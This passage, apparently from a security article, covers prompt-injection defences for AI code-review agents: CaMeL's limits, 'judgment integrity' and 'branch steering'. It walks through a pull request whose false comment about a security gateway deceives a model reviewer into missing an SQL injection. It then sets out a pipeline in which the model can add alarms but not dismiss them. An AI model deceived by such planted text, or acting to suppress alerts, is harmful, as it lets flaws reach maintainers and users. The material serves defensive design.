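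CaMeL also uses more computing than an undefended agent. On the median AgentDojo task, it needed 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

These drawbacks would probably be smaller for a simple review, which reads one change and posts one result. They are harder to avoid for an agent that searches a repository, because it chooses each file based on what it has just read. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Its planning model writes branches for many possible situations in advance, and this approach kept up to 57% of the leading models' performance. For a review of public code, a simpler solution is to let the agent read anything and restrict only what it can send or change.

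### Neither design guarantees a correct verdict

Suppose the pull request contains the login function and the false comment about the gateway. In the three-line CaMeL program, the comment leads the isolated model to answer that the change adds no vulnerability. The interpreter posts that answer as planned, so the result is wrong even though every action was authorised.

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, call the missing property judgment integrity. Let q be the user's question, d the material under review and J(q, d) the agent's decision. An attacker adds δ, text that does not change the correct answer. Judgment integrity requires that

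J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

In the example, d is the login function and δ is the false comment, so the verdict should be the same with or without the comment. Qu and colleagues conclude that CaMeL fully protects the agent's instructions and data flows but does not provide this property. The definition sets a goal but does not give the model a way to check whether the gateway exists.

A wrong verdict becomes more dangerous when the plan acts on it. Suppose the plan is to merge pull request 57 if the isolated model finds no flaw. The attacker does not need to add a merge step, because the user has already authorised one. Foerster and colleagues call it branch steering when false data makes an approved plan take the branch the attacker prefers.

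Labelling untrusted data does not necessarily stop the merge. The number 57 came from the user, so the merge call contains no untrusted data, even though an untrusted answer determined whether the call would happen. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that labels that track data but not branches are not enough for every plan. A system can also track what determined each branch and refuse the merge, but the project then needs something other than the model's verdict to authorise it.

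### One pull request, four checks

Suppose an outside contributor submits the original login function with the false comment about the gateway. A static analyser, an isolated model reviewer, a set of tests and a maintainer each check the pull request. The first three run on separate, disposable machines without the project's credentials, and their settings come from the trusted branch.

The static analyser, CodeQL, ignores the comment, follows the visitor's input into the database command and raises an alert. A deceived model cannot affect this step unless it has permission to close alerts or change CodeQL's settings, so the project gives it neither permission. The contributor might still have rewritten the code to exploit a gap in CodeQL's rules.

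**Isolated model reviewer.** The model can read the change and the rest of the public repository, but it cannot run code. It has to return its result in a fixed format:

```json
{"verdict": "no_flaw_found", "type": null, "file": null, "line": null}
```

A small program checks that each field has a permitted value and posts the result. Here the false comment has deceived the model into missing the SQL injection. The model could also have invented a flaw and wasted the maintainer's time, but it could not have published a key, because its machine held none. A normal review has no reason to contact an unapproved address, so the project should record and investigate any attempt by the machine to do so.

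Maintainers usually want an explanation as well. A text field for it would make the report more useful but would also let the attacker influence what the maintainer reads. The posting program can remove links and label the explanation as unverified, but it cannot check whether the explanation is true.

The testing step runs the contributor's code, so it would need isolation even in a pipeline without a language model. The project runs its own tests from the trusted branch, because the contributor may have changed the ones in the pull request. A test that submits a name containing a quotation mark could expose the flaw. If the project has no such test, the function will probably pass. A deceived model could leave out such a test if it chose which ones to run, so in this pipeline it does not choose them.

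To report the results, the project can follow a pattern from GitHub Security Lab. One job runs the contributor's code without secrets and saves the results in a file. A second job, which has permission to comment but does not run that code, reads the file and posts the results. The second job must treat the file as untrusted, because malicious code could write that every test had passed. In the Lab's example, the file also contains the pull request number, which the code could change to send the comment to the wrong place.

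**Maintainer.** The maintainer sees an alert from CodeQL, a verdict of "no flaw found" from the model and a set of passed tests. The remaining danger is that the maintainer trusts the verdict and dismisses the alert. The maintainer should read the flagged lines and ask for evidence that the gateway exists, such as its settings. It is simpler to request a parameterised query, which changes two lines and makes the function safe from SQL injection with or without the gateway.

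If the maintainer merges the change, a new machine builds the release from the trusted branch. It receives no files from the review machines, so nothing a deceived agent leaves on them can reach a job that holds the release credentials.

### Why the model cannot cancel an alarm

In this pipeline, the model can add a warning but cannot remove one. Let A, M and T be true if the analyser, the model or the tests raise an alarm. The project holds the pull request for a closer look if

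A or M or T

An attacker who deceives the model can make M false but does not change A or T, so the pipeline still catches as many flaws as it would without the model. If the project instead required the analyser and the model to agree, deceiving the model would also suppress the analyser's findings.

In the earlier example of two tools, the analyser missed 30 of 100 flaws. If an attacker can make the model miss all 100, a project that acts on an alarm from either tool still misses only those 30, while a project that requires alarms from both misses all 100.

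The disadvantage is that the analyser's false alarms remain, and a model filter removed at least 94% of them in the Tencent test. A project can keep much of the filter's benefit by letting the model sort alerts instead of closing them. It can also limit automatic dismissal to code that outsiders cannot influence, although an attacker with a stolen employee account could get around that restriction. Only a person should close alerts on an outsider's pull request, and they should record the reason.

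Hostile text in a shared file could also make the model report nonexistent flaws in other people's changes, delaying the project. Maintainers should therefore be able to overrule the model after looking at the code.

### When people approve by habit

Human approval may seem a weak foundation for this design because of prompt fatigue, which both Beurer-Kellner and colleagues and Costa and colleagues warn about. Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious. A developer would see a malicious request once every 100 working days on average, and few people would read every request carefully for that long.

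Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that a request for approval may not reveal the danger. An agent that cannot install a malicious package could add a reference to it in the code, using only commands that would not look obviously harmful to the person approving them. The developer might then install the package when the program fails to start.

Part of the solution is to ask people for approval less often. An agent with read-only access on an isolated machine does not need permission to open each file, so people can save their attention for merges, releases and dismissed alerts. Better planning can also help. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents Prudentia, an agent that considers security policies when it plans its steps. It completed more tasks with less human oversight than earlier systems that enforced the same policies but did not use them in planning.

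A summary written by the deceived model would repeat the false claim about the gateway, so the approval page should show the person the changed lines and the analyser's path, and identify the contributor as the source of the gateway claim. The Prudentia paper leaves approval screens that resist manipulation to future work.

A maintainer may still approve the login function out of habit. Even then, the restrictions on the model's machine would protect the project's keys, but they would not keep the flaw out of the next release. For code that handles logins or payments, a project can require a second person to confirm any dismissed alert, as Tencent does. This is practical for a few serious alerts, but requiring it for every warning would recreate the problem of fatigue.
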